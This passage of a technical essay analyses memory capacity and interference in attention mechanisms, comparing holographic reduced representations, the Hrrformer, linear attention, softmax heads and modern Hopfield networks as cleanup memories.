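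The scores could contain a lot of noise, as a rough calculation shows. The malware model divides 256 features among 8 heads, so each head binds vectors of 32 elements. If these were random vectors with unitary roles, and a query matched its key perfectly in a sequence of 16,384 pairs, the right value would have an expected cosine of about 0.008 with the retrieved vector. The cosines of unrelated values would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.18. Reading out a single pair would be practically impossible, with or without softmax. However, the learned vectors aren't random, and a file has only 256 possible byte values, so many of its pairs resemble one another and can reinforce each other in the sum. The scores may therefore reflect regularities across the whole file more than any single pair.

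Softmax can select only weakly here because its inputs are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1. No weight can exceed another by a factor of more than $e^2$, or about 7.4, and in a sequence of 1,024 tokens the largest possible weight is 0.7%. A temperature could raise this limit, but Alam and colleagues found that adding one made no meaningful difference to the results. The softmax step therefore doesn't replace a noisy vector with the nearest clean one.

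A simpler explanation is that the last step discards the noisy vectors. The output consists of the original values, and the retrieved vectors affect it only through one number per position. Alam and colleagues note that returning the original values avoids the problem of vectors without the right random distribution. They don't report a version that multiplies the values by the raw cosines or by equal weights, either of which would show how much of the improvement comes from softmax.

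### Bricken's objection

Trenton Bricken, who co-wrote the paper that related attention to sparse distributed memory, objected before the ICML version appeared. In *HRRs Can't Recast Self Attention* (November 2022), Bricken argued that the model doesn't reproduce attention, because it gives every position in the sequence the same weights. A language model that predicts the next token needs weights specific to the current query.

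As Bricken describes the method, it adds up all the queries and unbinds the memory once, with the inverse of that sum. Comparing the result with the value $v_j$ then gives approximately

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} k_j\cdot q_i + \text{noise},$$

in which every query has contributed to the score of every item. (His derivation also replaces the inverse of the sum with the sum of the inverses, which is valid for the involution but not for the exact inverse that the Hrrformer uses.)

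Neither known version of the paper works this way. Both the 2023 text and the workshop version, which Alam and colleagues presented three months before the post, unbind each query separately. Their university's repository added the workshop version in October 2022, which fits Bricken's remark that the paper had been posted recently. But there may have been another draft, since an undated abstract by Alam and colleagues on the site of EleutherAI, a research group, combines wording from the 2023 paper with a speed figure from 2022. It's unclear whether Bricken read a draft that added up the queries or misread the one that didn't. He couldn't have checked the published code, because Alam announced its release only the following June, in *Hrrformer Paper & Code* (2023).

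Bricken's main conclusion still holds after the correction. In both versions, each head has one weight per position, a vector of length $T$, which Alam and colleagues contrast with the matrix of a standard transformer. Separate queries change how the model computes these weights but don't give each position its own set. The consequence differs slightly from the one Bricken describes. If each position summed the values under shared weights, all the outputs would be identical. The Hrrformer omits the sum, so its outputs differ, but each contains only the value from its own position.

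Bricken considers repairing the method by building up the sums token by token, so that each position uses only what precedes it, or by keeping the queries separate. He argues that both repairs bring back the quadratic complexity that the method was supposed to avoid. A running sum of bound pairs needs only one addition per token, and each unbinding takes the same time however long the text is, so the quadratic growth comes from the comparisons. To give every position its own weights, the model has to compare each of $T$ retrieved vectors with up to $T$ values. Ordinary attention makes as many comparisons, but it compares the query with the keys directly and has no crosstalk in its scores. The Hrrformer avoids the quadratic growth by making one comparison per position, which also limits it to one weight per position.

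Bricken also suspected that the benchmark results came from faulty masking, which would let a model see tokens it is supposed to predict. That is unlikely for these tasks, because the model classifies a complete sequence and is allowed to see all of it. The published code does have a smaller flaw, because it masks padding (the filler tokens that bring short inputs up to a fixed length) only at the softmax, after the padding has entered the bound sum. The padding adds crosstalk and could reveal the original input's length.

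Alam and colleagues don't cite the post in their 2023 paper, and they don't appear to have replied to it elsewhere. They do state in the 2023 paper that the layer isn't mathematically equivalent to attention. The workshop version lacks that statement, but reviewers could just as well have prompted the change.

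## Interference and capacity in the two kinds of memory

As an HRR memory fills up, crosstalk accumulates until the answer can't be distinguished from it. A softmax head fails instead because the target's share of the weight shrinks as the number of competing keys grows.

### Crosstalk in a vector of fixed length

Suppose an HRR memory holds $N$ pairs in $d$ dimensions, and all its roles are unitary. Unbinding then returns the target filler exactly, plus $N-1$ crosstalk vectors. Each of these has a length of about 1 and points in a random direction, so its dot product with any known vector has a mean of zero and a variance of $1/d$. The variances add up, and every similarity test in the cleanup memory has noise with a standard deviation of

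$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{N-1}{d}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{N}{d}}.$$

The right filler scores about 1 and the wrong ones about 0, each with this noise on top. The cleanup memory returns the right filler only if it outscores every wrong one. Among 10,000 independent normal scores, the highest lies on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. For $d = 1{,}024$ and a codebook (the list of known vectors) of 10,000 items, this gives:

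| Pairs stored | Noise $\sigma$ | Right item, on average | Best wrong item, on average | Correct reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.38 | practically all |
| 100 | 0.31 | 1 | 1.20 | about 27% |

Accuracy falls smoothly between these cases, reaching 99% at about 26 pairs. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* describes a capacity theory of this form and reports that the theory's predictions closely match measured accuracy.

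The size of the codebook matters much less than the number of pairs. The highest of $M$ noisy scores grows only as $\sqrt{2\ln M}$, so the highest noise score matches the signal when $N$ reaches roughly $d/(2\ln M)$, or 56 pairs in this example. If $N$ stays fixed, the codebook can grow exponentially with the dimension. *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020) cites this result for HRR, and its own tests with sums of ten vectors showed no qualitative difference between architectures.

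*Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) puts the capacity of many vector symbolic models at about 0.5 bits per neuron. At that rate, a vector of 1,024 numbers, one per neuron, would hold about 512 bits. Choosing one of 10,000 items takes 13.3 bits, so 512 bits would be enough for about 38 choices.

### The same law in linear attention

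Linear attention follows the same law, with the size of its matrix in place of $d$. For $n$ pairs of random unit keys and values, Qiao proves that the expected squared error of a read is exactly $(n-1)/d_k$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Comparing the result with one candidate value divides the variance by the length of a value, $d_v$, so the noise in each similarity test is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{d_k\,d_v}}.$$

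A 32 × 32 matrix therefore has the same noise as an HRR vector of 1,024 numbers. In both memories, the noise depends on the ratio of pairs to stored numbers.

These two formulas lead to different capacities. The number of pairs a memory can hold is proportional to $d_k$ if a read has to reproduce a value faithfully, and grows almost as $d_k^2$ if it only has to identify the right value among the stored ones. Qiao simulated keys of 16 to 256 elements and measured exponents of 1.22 and 1.89 respectively, attributing the first exponent's excess over 1 to a finite-size effect that shrinks as keys get longer. In the HRR memory with ten pairs, the crosstalk has nine times the squared length of the target, so the read is a very poor copy, yet the cleanup memory almost never picks the wrong item.

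Trained networks roughly match this theory. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, used multi-query associative recall, a standard test in which a model reads random key-value pairs and must produce the right value when a key appears again. With a state of $S = 1{,}024$ numbers, linear attention and DeltaNet recalled about 32 pairs, or one pair per 32 numbers. The ratio was about the same at state sizes of 256 and 4,096, and accuracy fell smoothly as the models received more pairs.

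Changing the number of parameters or heads at a fixed state size made little difference. Qiao found the same in a separate experiment, where state size alone explained 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the error.

Vocabulary size also has roughly the expected effect. When Lindqvist and Orvieto enlarged the vocabulary from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens, recall dropped from $S/32$ to $S/36$. If recall is inversely proportional to the logarithm of vocabulary size, as the HRR formula suggests, it should drop to about $S/37$.

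From the second ratio, they predicted that one layer of a 340-million-parameter language model could recall about 3,600 pairs. They trained single layers of that size on 4,096 pairs in a context of 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet recalled 3,442 pairs (84%) and plain linear attention recalled 3,018 (74%). The predicted figure implies a state of about 130,000 numbers, and the random-vector formula allows more than 90% correct reads for a state of that size. The holographic theory is therefore a good quantitative guide to linear attention.

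### The margin that softmax needs

The rows of a softmax cache don't mix until the head reads them. *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (2018) describes a similar contrast within vector symbolic memory. When a vector holds a single item, errors come only from collisions between code vectors. With even two items in the sum, crosstalk becomes the main source of error, and the codebook has to be far smaller.

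For softmax, suppose the target's score exceeds those of the other $n-1$ items by a margin $m$. The target's weight is then

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{m}}{e^{m} + n - 1},$$

and solving for the margin gives

$$m = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

Keeping 0.9 of the weight on the target requires a margin of $\ln(9(n-1))$, which is about 9.1 with 1,000 items and 13.7 with 100,000. Each tenfold increase in context adds 2.3 to the required margin. An inverse temperature of $\beta$ divides the required difference in raw scores by $\beta$.

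The dimension of the keys does not appear in this formula, but it matters indirectly because it limits how many keys can be far enough apart to leave a margin. The margin and inverse temperature limit how many items a head can read, and the head's storage grows with the number of items.

A weight of 0.9 is also a stricter requirement than it may seem. If the margin stays at 9.1 while the context grows from 1,000 items to 100,000, the target's weight falls to 8%. But if the values are random unit vectors, the ones sharing the other 92% mostly cancel, and their weighted sum has a length of only about 0.003. The output still points almost exactly towards the right value, but at 8% of its length. In a trained model, the values may share a common component, which doesn't average out, and the rest of the token's running vector can be much larger than such a small contribution.

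### Signal-to-noise ratios for both reads

In July 2026, Ghriss and Chakraborty compared the two reads by dividing the expected squared length of the target's contribution by that of all the others. They call an item "ideally retrievable" if the ratio exceeds 1. For $T$ stored items and keys with $p$ elements, they obtain

$$\text{linear: } \frac{p}{T-p}, \qquad \text{softmax: } \frac{e^{2(1-\mu)/\tau}}{T-1}, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{\frac{T-p}{p\,(T-1)}},$$

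where $\tau$ is the temperature. The linear ratio exceeds 1 only while $T$ is less than $2p$. The capacity of softmax grows exponentially with the inverse temperature $1/\tau$.

The formulas assume more items than key dimensions, unit-length queries and keys, a query that matches its key perfectly, and independent random values with no preferred direction. They also assume that every wrong key overlaps the query by the same amount, $\mu$. This amount is the Welch bound, the smallest possible value of the largest overlap among $T$ unit vectors, and most sets of keys can't reach it.

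With 1,000 items and keys of length 64, the linear ratio is 0.07. At a temperature of 1/8, which Ghriss and Chakraborty give as typical for heads of this size with query-key normalisation, the softmax ratio is about 1,300. At a temperature of 1, it is 0.006, which is worse than the linear read. The advantage of softmax comes from the exponential acting on a large enough difference in scores.

The threshold of 1 is strict for a linear memory followed by a cleanup memory. In the HRR example with ten pairs, identification succeeds even though the ratio is only 1/9. For softmax, the threshold is lenient. At a temperature of 1/8, the formula gives a capacity of about 1.2 million items, but with that many items the target receives less than 0.1% of the weight.

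### Recall beyond the training length

Ghriss and Chakraborty also ran the associative recall test. They trained small models on up to 64 pairs in 256 tokens and tested them on up to 1,024 pairs in 4,096 tokens. The table gives the share of correct answers and, in brackets, the number of values in each fixed-size memory.

| Model | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
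| Softmax without position information | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Softmax with rotary encoding | 0.994 | 0.658 | 0.134 | 0.012 |
| DeltaNet (8,192) | 0.992 | 0.733 | 0.249 | 0.047 |
| DeltaNet (65,536) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.865 | 0.342 |
| Linear attention, squared scores (266,240) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| The same with the delta rule (266,240) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

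Softmax attention without position information recalls every pair at 16 times the training length, with no sign of a storage limit. Adding rotary encoding reduces its accuracy at 4,096 tokens to about 1%, although the exponential, parameter count and cache size stay the same. The signal-to-noise formula assumes that a query matches its key perfectly wherever the key is. With rotary encoding, the match depends on distance, and the longest distances never occurred in training.

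A smaller version of the squared-score model drops from 0.970 to 0.003 with rotary encoding, so the softmax itself isn't the cause of the failure. The ideal bound on the read assumes well-placed keys and queries, which training doesn't always produce.

The fixed-size memories also fail to generalise. In the longest test, the larger DeltaNet answers about 350 of the 1,024 queries correctly, although at one pair per 32 numbers it has room for all of them. Lindqvist and Orvieto obtained that ratio by training and testing models at the same load.

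Length extrapolation can't explain every failure. Ghriss and Chakraborty also trained language models with 340 million parameters and tested them on retrieving an item hidden in a text of about 1,000 tokens, well within the training length. Gated DeltaNet retrieved a word in 99.6% of cases but a long random string (a 128-bit identifier) in only 0.4%. Softmax attention retrieved the identifier in 95.6% of cases. The squared-score model retrieved it in 75.8%, while a version with half the state did so in 91.0%, so a larger memory doesn't guarantee better recall.

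### Dispersion and length-dependent temperature

If the score margin stays the same as the context grows, softmax spreads its weight over more items. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that in a transformer with a finite vocabulary and continuous layers, every head that attends to the whole context must disperse in this way at some length. In such a transformer, a head's scores lie within a range of some fixed width $\delta$, however long the context is. No item's weight can then exceed $e^{\delta}/n$, which tends to zero as the number of items $n$ grows.

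The theorem doesn't give a practical length because that depends on the score range $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues measured $\delta$ in two Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.69 across heads in the 2B model and 5.82 in the 7B model. At that length, a range of 5.69 limits a single token to about 7% of the weight, and reaching 90% would require a range of 10.5. Most heads therefore can't single out one token even in a fairly short text. A few could do so in a very long one. The widest range in the 2B model was 14.78, enough to keep 90% of the weight on one item among about 290,000 if all the others share the lowest score. The widest range in the 7B model was 32.74, which would suffice for trillions of items.

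A single attention head trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Dilution probably explains only part of this drop, because a larger set drawn from the same distribution also contains more items close to the maximum, which shrinks the margin.

Veličković and colleagues then lowered the temperature whenever the weights were too spread out. Accuracy rose only to 57.7% at 1,024 items and 14.0% at 16,384. A lower temperature gives more weight to the item with the highest score, which in large sets is often the wrong one. The method worked better when Gemma 2B also used it during fine-tuning, improving results on nearly all of thirty algorithmic tasks, but they still call it ad hoc.

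Another remedy is to raise the inverse temperature as the context gets longer. If the margin in raw scores is constant, the formula for $m$ suggests that the inverse temperature should grow in proportion to $\ln n$. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is the critical rate in a simplified model. All tokens there collapse towards a single direction if the increase is slower, and each token attends only to itself if it is faster.

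Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the right rate depends on more than length. They count the items whose score lies within a distance $t$ of the highest, including the highest itself, and call this number $N(t)$. The critical inverse temperature is of the order of

$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0}\, \frac{\ln N(t)}{t}.$$

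Well below $\Lambda$, the top two items get almost the same weight, and well above it one item gets nearly everything. If 999 competitors lie 1 below the top score, $\Lambda$ is $\ln 1000 = 6.9$. If ten of them lie only 0.1 below the top score, $\Lambda$ rises to $\ln 11/0.1 = 24$, so a few near-ties can matter more than the length of the context.

Existing methods use rates ranging from $\sqrt{\ln n}$ to $(\ln n)^2$. Hayase and Karakida found that Qwen-7B-Chat predicted text best with an exponent of 2 to 2.5 on $\ln n$ when the context exceeded its training length. In a 124-million-parameter model that learned an inverse temperature for each position, the best-fitting exponent was 0.4 to 0.5. Counting near-ties in the scores gave exponents of 1.7 to 2.3 for Qwen and 0.5 to 0.7 for the small model. These exponents are rough, because the Qwen counts come from only nine documents and each fit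 covers a narrow range of lengths, but they do rule out a single rule for all models.

Experiments support some scaling of the attention scores with length. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) tested retrieval from long texts with a model that combines linear and softmax attention. Multiplying the scores by a constant helped, and multiplying them by a factor that grew logarithmically with position helped more. *TabICLv2* (2026), a model for tabular data, lists variants whose temperature depends on the query or on the content of the context. All these methods sharpen the read, which makes the response to a sum of cues even less additive.

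Replacing softmax's exponential removes the dependence on length. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses $\alpha$-entmax, a relative of softmax that can give items a weight of exactly zero. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an item whose score exceeds every other score by at least 2 receives all the weight, however many other items there are.

### The capacity curve of a transformer

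Softmax attention doesn't show the smooth decline in recall that the holographic reading predicts as the number of pairs approaches a fixed fraction of the memory's size. Under that reading, a head with keys and values of length 64 would have a matrix of 4,096 numbers and, at one pair per 32 numbers, would recall about 128 pairs. Without position information, Ghriss and Chakraborty's model recalls all 1,024 pairs with heads of this size.

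Proponents of the analogy treat the growing cache as the bound sum, which changes the prediction. The number of pairs and the size of the memory then increase together, so the crosstalk stays constant and the predicted curve is flat. This fits the perfect scores but leaves out the margin and the temperature, and the accuracy of a softmax read depends on both.

Models with rotary encoding follow a third curve, which is flat within the training length and drops steeply beyond it. Lindqvist and Orvieto fine-tuned a softmax model and a DeltaNet of about 340 million parameters to copy passages of up to 4,096 tokens, giving them the correct preceding tokens at every step. The softmax model copied perfectly up to that length but got 3% of tokens right at 8,192. DeltaNet reached 99.8% at 4,096 and fell gradually to 62% at 16,384.

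Before this fine-tuning, DeltaNet got 56% of tokens right in a passage of 2,048 tokens, compared with 95.4% for softmax. It could predict about half of the tokens without having seen the passage, so it was hardly using its memory. Fine-tuning fixed this without enlarging the state.

The same weakness appears in ordinary text. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured how well four linear models predict a rare token when it occurs for the second time, at least 512 tokens after the first. If the preceding token is different from the first time, their loss is 0.02 to 0.20 nats higher than that of softmax (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). If the preceding token is the same, and so provides an exact cue, the gap is 0.52 to 0.85 nats, which means the linear models give the right token only about 43% to 59% of the probability that softmax gives it, on a geometric average.

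A full memory doesn't seem to be the main cause of the linear models' weaker recall. Repeated rare word pairs account for only 1.7% of the tokens in the text, so training does little to reward exact recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated sentences within the training texts and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from distant context. All four linear models then matched the ordinary softmax model on distant repeated pairs with no increase in state size, though their general language modelling became slightly worse.

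## Is softmax a cleanup memory?

The usual cleanup formula is $M^{\top}\,\text{hardmax}(Mp)$. Replacing hardmax with softmax gives the modern Hopfield network, a model of memory that *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl et al., 2020) equated with transformer attention. The case for reading softmax as a cleanup memory therefore depends on two claims, that a modern Hopfield network can clean up noisy vectors and that an attention head is such a network. The first is true if the inverse temperature is high enough, and the second requires a head whose keys and values are the same vectors.

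### The modern Hopfield network

John Hopfield's 1982 network stores patterns of +1s and −1s in a matrix, which is the sum of each pattern's outer product with itself. Multiplying a damaged pattern by this matrix and keeping only the signs usually gives a better copy, and repeating the step leads to a stored pattern. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2023) notes that researchers have occasionally proposed the network for vector symbolic cleanup. *Vector Symbolic Finite State Machines in Attractor Neural Networks* (2022) uses a similar network to store and clean up the vectors that represent a machine's states. But a Hopfield network of 1,000 elements can store only about 138 random patterns, even if some errors are acceptable.

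Later work raised the capacity by changing the network's energy, a number that falls as the state approaches a stored pattern. Hopfield's energy depends on the squares of the dot products between the state and the patterns. In 2016 Krotov and Hopfield used higher powers, and a year later Demircigil and colleagues used the exponential. Ramsauer and colleagues extended the exponential version from binary to continuous vectors. If the columns of $X$ are the stored patterns $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and $\xi$ is the current state, the energy (up to a constant) and the update are

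$$E = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot \xi} + \frac12\lVert\xi\rVert^2, \qquad \xi^{\text{new}} = X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^{\top}\xi).$$

The first term of the energy is lower when the state matches some pattern, and the second stops the state from growing without limit. Repeating the update brings the energy down to a stationary value. *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) describes one update as a gradient descent step of size 1 on this energy. If the query is the state, the patterns serve as both keys and values, and $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d_k}$, the update is exactly the output of an attention head.

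How well one update works depends on how far a pattern stands apart from the others. Ramsauer and colleagues define the separation of pattern $i$ as

$$\Delta_i = x_i\cdot x_i - \max_{j\neq i} x_i\cdot x_j,$$

which is 1 for a unit vector perpendicular to all the others. If no pattern is longer than $L$, one update starting from $\xi$ lands within

$$2(N-1)\,L\,e^{-\beta(\Delta_i - 2Lr)}$$

of the pattern, where $r$ is the distance from the pattern to the query or to the pattern's own fixed point, whichever is larger. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. The error falls exponentially as the separation grows, but only if the query starts close enough. For perpendicular unit vectors, the bound says nothing useful unless the query is within 0.5 of the pattern.

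The storage theorem concerns random patterns of length $K\sqrt{d-1}$. With probability $1-p$, the network can store at least $\sqrt{p}\,c^{(d-1)/4}$ of them, where $c$ depends on $\beta$, $K$, $p$ and, weakly, on $d$. For $\beta = 1$, $K = 3$, $p = 0.001$ and $d = 20$, Ramsauer and colleagues give $c \approx 3.15$, which guarantees only seven patterns. In 100 dimensions, the same formula guarantees about 45 billion. But these patterns are about 30 units long, so each has a dot product of about 890 with itself. Unit vectors would need an inverse temperature $\beta$ of about 890 to have the same effect. The theorem counts patterns that the update can tell apart, and the matrix $X$ still needs a column for each.

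### Cleaning a noisy filler

Most HRR reads violate the distance condition. With ten pairs in memory and unitary roles, the crosstalk in a read has a length of about 3, far more than 0.5. Softmax can still clean up such a read because crosstalk points in a random direction and has only a small dot product with any known vector. The bound is stricter because it allows for noise in the worst possible direction.

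Plate's read of the agent in "Mark ate the fish" had dot products of 0.62 with Mark, 0.47 with John and 0.41 with Paul. For a codebook of just these three people, one softmax update gives these weights:

| Inverse temperature | Mark | John | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The transformer's usual scaling multiplies the scores by $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.044$ for 512-dimensional vectors, which gives each person about a third of the softmax weight. Softmax therefore works as a cleanup memory for unit vectors only if something else makes the scores large. In a trained transformer, queries and keys with large norms can do this.

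More updates don't always help. Suppose any two of the three people have a dot product of 0.6. At an inverse temperature of 10, repeated updates converge to about 95% of the weight on Mark. At 5, the first update puts 55% of the weight on Mark, but further updates even out the weights until each person has a third. Ramsauer and colleagues call such a fixed point a metastable state, an average over patterns that are similar to one another and well separated from the rest. If no pattern is well separated from the others, the fixed point is close to the average of the whole memory.

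Softmax also gives every item a nonzero weight, so it can't return exactly Mark. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024) proves that some alternatives can. Sparsemax, which sets low weights to zero, returns a stored pattern without error in one step if that pattern's dot product with the query exceeds every other pattern's by at least $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. Mark's dot product exceeds John's by 0.15, so sparsemax returns exactly Mark at any $\beta$ above 6.7. Like softmax, though, sparsemax can't indicate that nothing in the codebook is close enough to the query.

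### Vector symbolic systems that use or propose it

Some vector symbolic systems have a softmax cleanup in the full sense. Resonator networks factor a vector that is the product of several unknown vectors. In an example from *Self-Attention Based Semantic Decomposition in Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Yeung, Poduval and Imani, 2024), a medium-sized blue 7 is the elementwise product of three vectors, one each for number, colour and size. The system has to find these three vectors, given their product and a codebook for each attribute. Trying every combination takes too long when there are many attributes.

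A resonator network starts by guessing the average of each codebook. For each factor in turn, it unbinds the current guesses for the other factors from the product and cleans the result against the codebook. The original version cleans with Hopfield's 1982 rule. Yeung and colleagues replace this with

$$\hat x^{\text{new}} = X\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\beta}{D}\,X^{\top}(s * \hat o)\right),$$

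where $s$ is the product, $\hat o$ is the product of the inverses of the other guesses, $*$ is elementwise multiplication and $D$ is the length of the vectors. They set $\beta$ to 250. That sounds like a hardmax, but it is gentle at the start. With three codebooks of 17 vectors each, the first unbinding returns the right factor at only $1/17^2$ of full strength, so its expected score is 0.87. Once the other two guesses are right, the score is 250. The same inverse temperature thus lets the network consider many candidates early on and commit to one later.

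In 1,000 trials per setting with vectors of +1s and −1s, both versions did about equally well on two factors. With more factors, the softmax version was more accurate, and its lead grew as the number of factors increased. It also needed far fewer iterations, while the original generally failed to converge within the limit. With continuous vectors, the original's accuracy was close to zero. These results show that softmax is a good cleanup step, but this "attention" uses one fixed codebook as both keys and values, and softmax is applied after unbinding.

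The vector-symbolic Lisp of Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly has the same order of operations. Its version of CAR, the Lisp function that returns the first member of a pair, unbinds the role for "left" and passes the result to the cleanup memory. They consider the modern Hopfield network the only candidate with enough capacity for arbitrary programs, but their implementation uses an ordinary lookup table, which they point out is the network's limit as $\beta$ goes to infinity. They also describe $\beta = 0$ as a linear memory, but at that setting softmax returns the same average for every probe.

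One of their reasons for caution is that a network that learns its patterns by gradient descent needs a backup of the old patterns whenever it adds a new one. Storing each pattern as a column of $X$ avoids this, but the network is then a lookup table that makes a soft choice among its entries, and every read still compares the probe with all of them. *Linearithmic Clean-up for Vector-Symbolic Key-Value Memory with Kroneker Rotation Products* (2025) aims to reduce that computation. It also points to a use for cleanup in erasing, since a memory has to retrieve an old value reliably before it can erase it properly. The delta rule in linear attention subtracts whatever the read returns, including any noise.

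### Cleaning an address and cleaning a content

In the resonator and the Lisp, softmax or hardmax compares a noisy filler with known fillers. In an attention head, softmax compares a query with keys before the head has used any value, so it cleans up the address, and nothing in the head checks the value. A query that only partly matches the colour key can still give that key nearly all the weight, and the head then returns nearly the same value as it would for a perfect query.

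An attention head can't clean up its values, because its output is linear in them when the query and keys are fixed. A cleanup memory can't be linear in what it cleans, since it has to map many noisy vectors to the same clean one. Suppose the cached value for colour is $0.8\,\text{red} + 0.6\,n$, where $n$ is noise perpendicular to every known vector. A cleanup memory that contains red, circle, small and blue returns red, but an attention head returns a vector whose cosine with red is 0.8, and raising the inverse temperature doesn't improve it.

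| Source of error | HRR read followed by cleanup | Softmax head |
|---|---|---|
| The cue is a noisy copy of the role | Cleanup removes the resulting noise | Softmax removes it if the right key still wins clearly |
| Other stored pairs add crosstalk | Cleanup removes it | A little of their values remains |
| The stored filler is noisy | Cleanup removes the noise | The noise passes through |
| The wrong item scores highest | Output is a clean but wrong filler | Output is the wrong value, as stored |

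The first three rows assume moderate noise. In the second row, "a little" refers to the attention weights, because the effect on the output also depends on the lengths of the value vectors. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* reports that many value vectors with very small attention weights were long enough to dominate the output. A codebook of vectors of equal length doesn't have this problem.

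A head can reduce noise in its values if the text contains several copies of the same value. If nine tokens carry red, each with independent noise, and their keys match the query equally well, averaging them keeps red at full strength and cuts the noise to a third of its length. This requires spreading the weight evenly over the copies, whereas cleaning an address requires concentrating it.

Ramsauer and colleagues' derivation applies a value matrix to the retrieved pattern, so each value is a linear function of its key, and retrieving a clean key also yields a clean value. For ordinary self-attention, they replace the product of the key and value matrices with a separate value matrix, and the values no longer depend on the keys. The values in a role–filler memory can't be a fixed linear function of the keys, since no fixed matrix turns the colour key into red for one object and blue for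 the next. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) accepts the equivalence as exact when keys and values are identical. When they differ, it notes, the output is still a softmax lookup but not automatically a fixed point of the energy.

The codebook also differs. Plate's cleanup memory must contain every item the system can produce, whereas a head has only the tokens of the current text, as transformed by the earlier layers. If the text mentions no blue object, the head has no clean blue vector to return. But it can return a name that never appeared in training, which a fixed codebook can't.

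### One update, often over many items

A Hopfield network can repeat its update until the state stops changing, but an attention head makes only one update. The next layer then compares the result with different keys, using different learned matrices. The head can't feed its output directly back in, because the output is a value and the update takes a query as input.

The residual connection departs from the Hopfield update as well. A gradient step of size $\gamma$ on Ramsauer and colleagues' energy gives

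$$\xi^{\text{new}} = (1-\gamma)\,\xi + \gamma\, X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^{\top}\xi),$$

so it removes a share $\gamma$ of the old state, including its noise. A transformer adds the head's output and keeps all of the old state. Layer normalisation may shrink the sum afterwards, but it shrinks signal and noise together.

Some researchers have redesigned the transformer to follow the theory more closely. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) treats each part of a layer as one gradient step on an energy function. This requires the layer to reuse its query and key matrices as its output and value matrices, which a standard transformer learns separately. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) derives ordinary self-attention as a limiting case of a more general Hopfield network. It reports that an attention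 layer based on the general version performs better on language and image tasks. These results are reasons to take the Hopfield view seriously as a guide to design, but they provide little evidence about whether ordinary attention heads perform cleanup.

For ordinary attention heads in BERT, a language model from 2018, Ramsauer and colleagues counted the fewest tokens that together receive 90% of a head's weight, and took the median over many sequences. They sorted the heads into four classes by this median, with boundaries at 256, 64 and 16 tokens for a text of 512 tokens. Heads that needed more than 256 tokens were abundant in the lower layers. The middle layers often had heads that needed 65 to 256 tokens and heads that needed at most 16, while heads that needed 17 to 64 predominated in the last layers.

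Softmax doesn't act as a cleanup memory in much of BERT, because a cleanup memory that returns an average of 256 items has failed. Ramsauer and colleagues describe the heads as working mostly in metastable states, but their count measures only how widely one softmax spreads its weight. They don't report repeating the update to check whether the output was near a fixed point, and it needn't be when the values are separate from the keys.

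The score ranges that Veličković and colleagues measured imply that most heads in the newer Gemma models also spread their weight widely in long texts. Concentrated weights are not enough to identify a cleanup step, because the weight may be on an attention sink. By Ramsauer and colleagues' count, a head with 95% of its weight on the first token would look like near-perfect retrieval of a single pattern, even though it may be returning almost nothing.

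### Rival readings of the same formula

Sparse distributed memory, which Pentti Kanerva introduced in 1988, fits attention better in two ways. Each stored item can have an address and a separate content, called a pointer, so the address of the letter "a" can hold a pointer to "b". The memory also works in a single step, though it can repeat that step.

The memory consists of many simulated neurons, each with a fixed, random binary address. To store an item, the memory adds the item's pointer to every neuron whose address differs from the item's address by at most a set number of bits. To read, it sums the contents of the neurons within the same distance of the query. Each item's weight in the sum is therefore proportional to the number of neurons within range of both its address and the query. That number falls almost exponentially as the distance between the item's address and the query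 grows, which is why the model resembles softmax.

Bricken and Pehlevan worked out this comparison in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* and tested it on translation models that normalise queries and keys and learn an inverse temperature for each head. The learned values lay between 10 and 25. At 10, a key with a cosine of 0.5 to the query gets 148 times the weight of a perpendicular key, and at 25, about 270,000 times. For 64-bit addresses, the best reading distance ranges from 5 bits, for storing as many items as possible, to 15, for tolerating noisy queries. The learned inverse temperatures lie between the values that match these distances. This is consistent with interpreting attention as a sparse distributed memory, but it is a weak test because the range is wide and the calculation assumes random addresses.

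Sparse distributed memory also cleans the content after the read, in a way that an attention head doesn't. After averaging the pointers, it sets each bit to 0 or 1 by majority. Bricken and Pehlevan relate this step to the linear projection and layer normalisation around an attention head, but neither operation pushes a number towards one of two permitted values.

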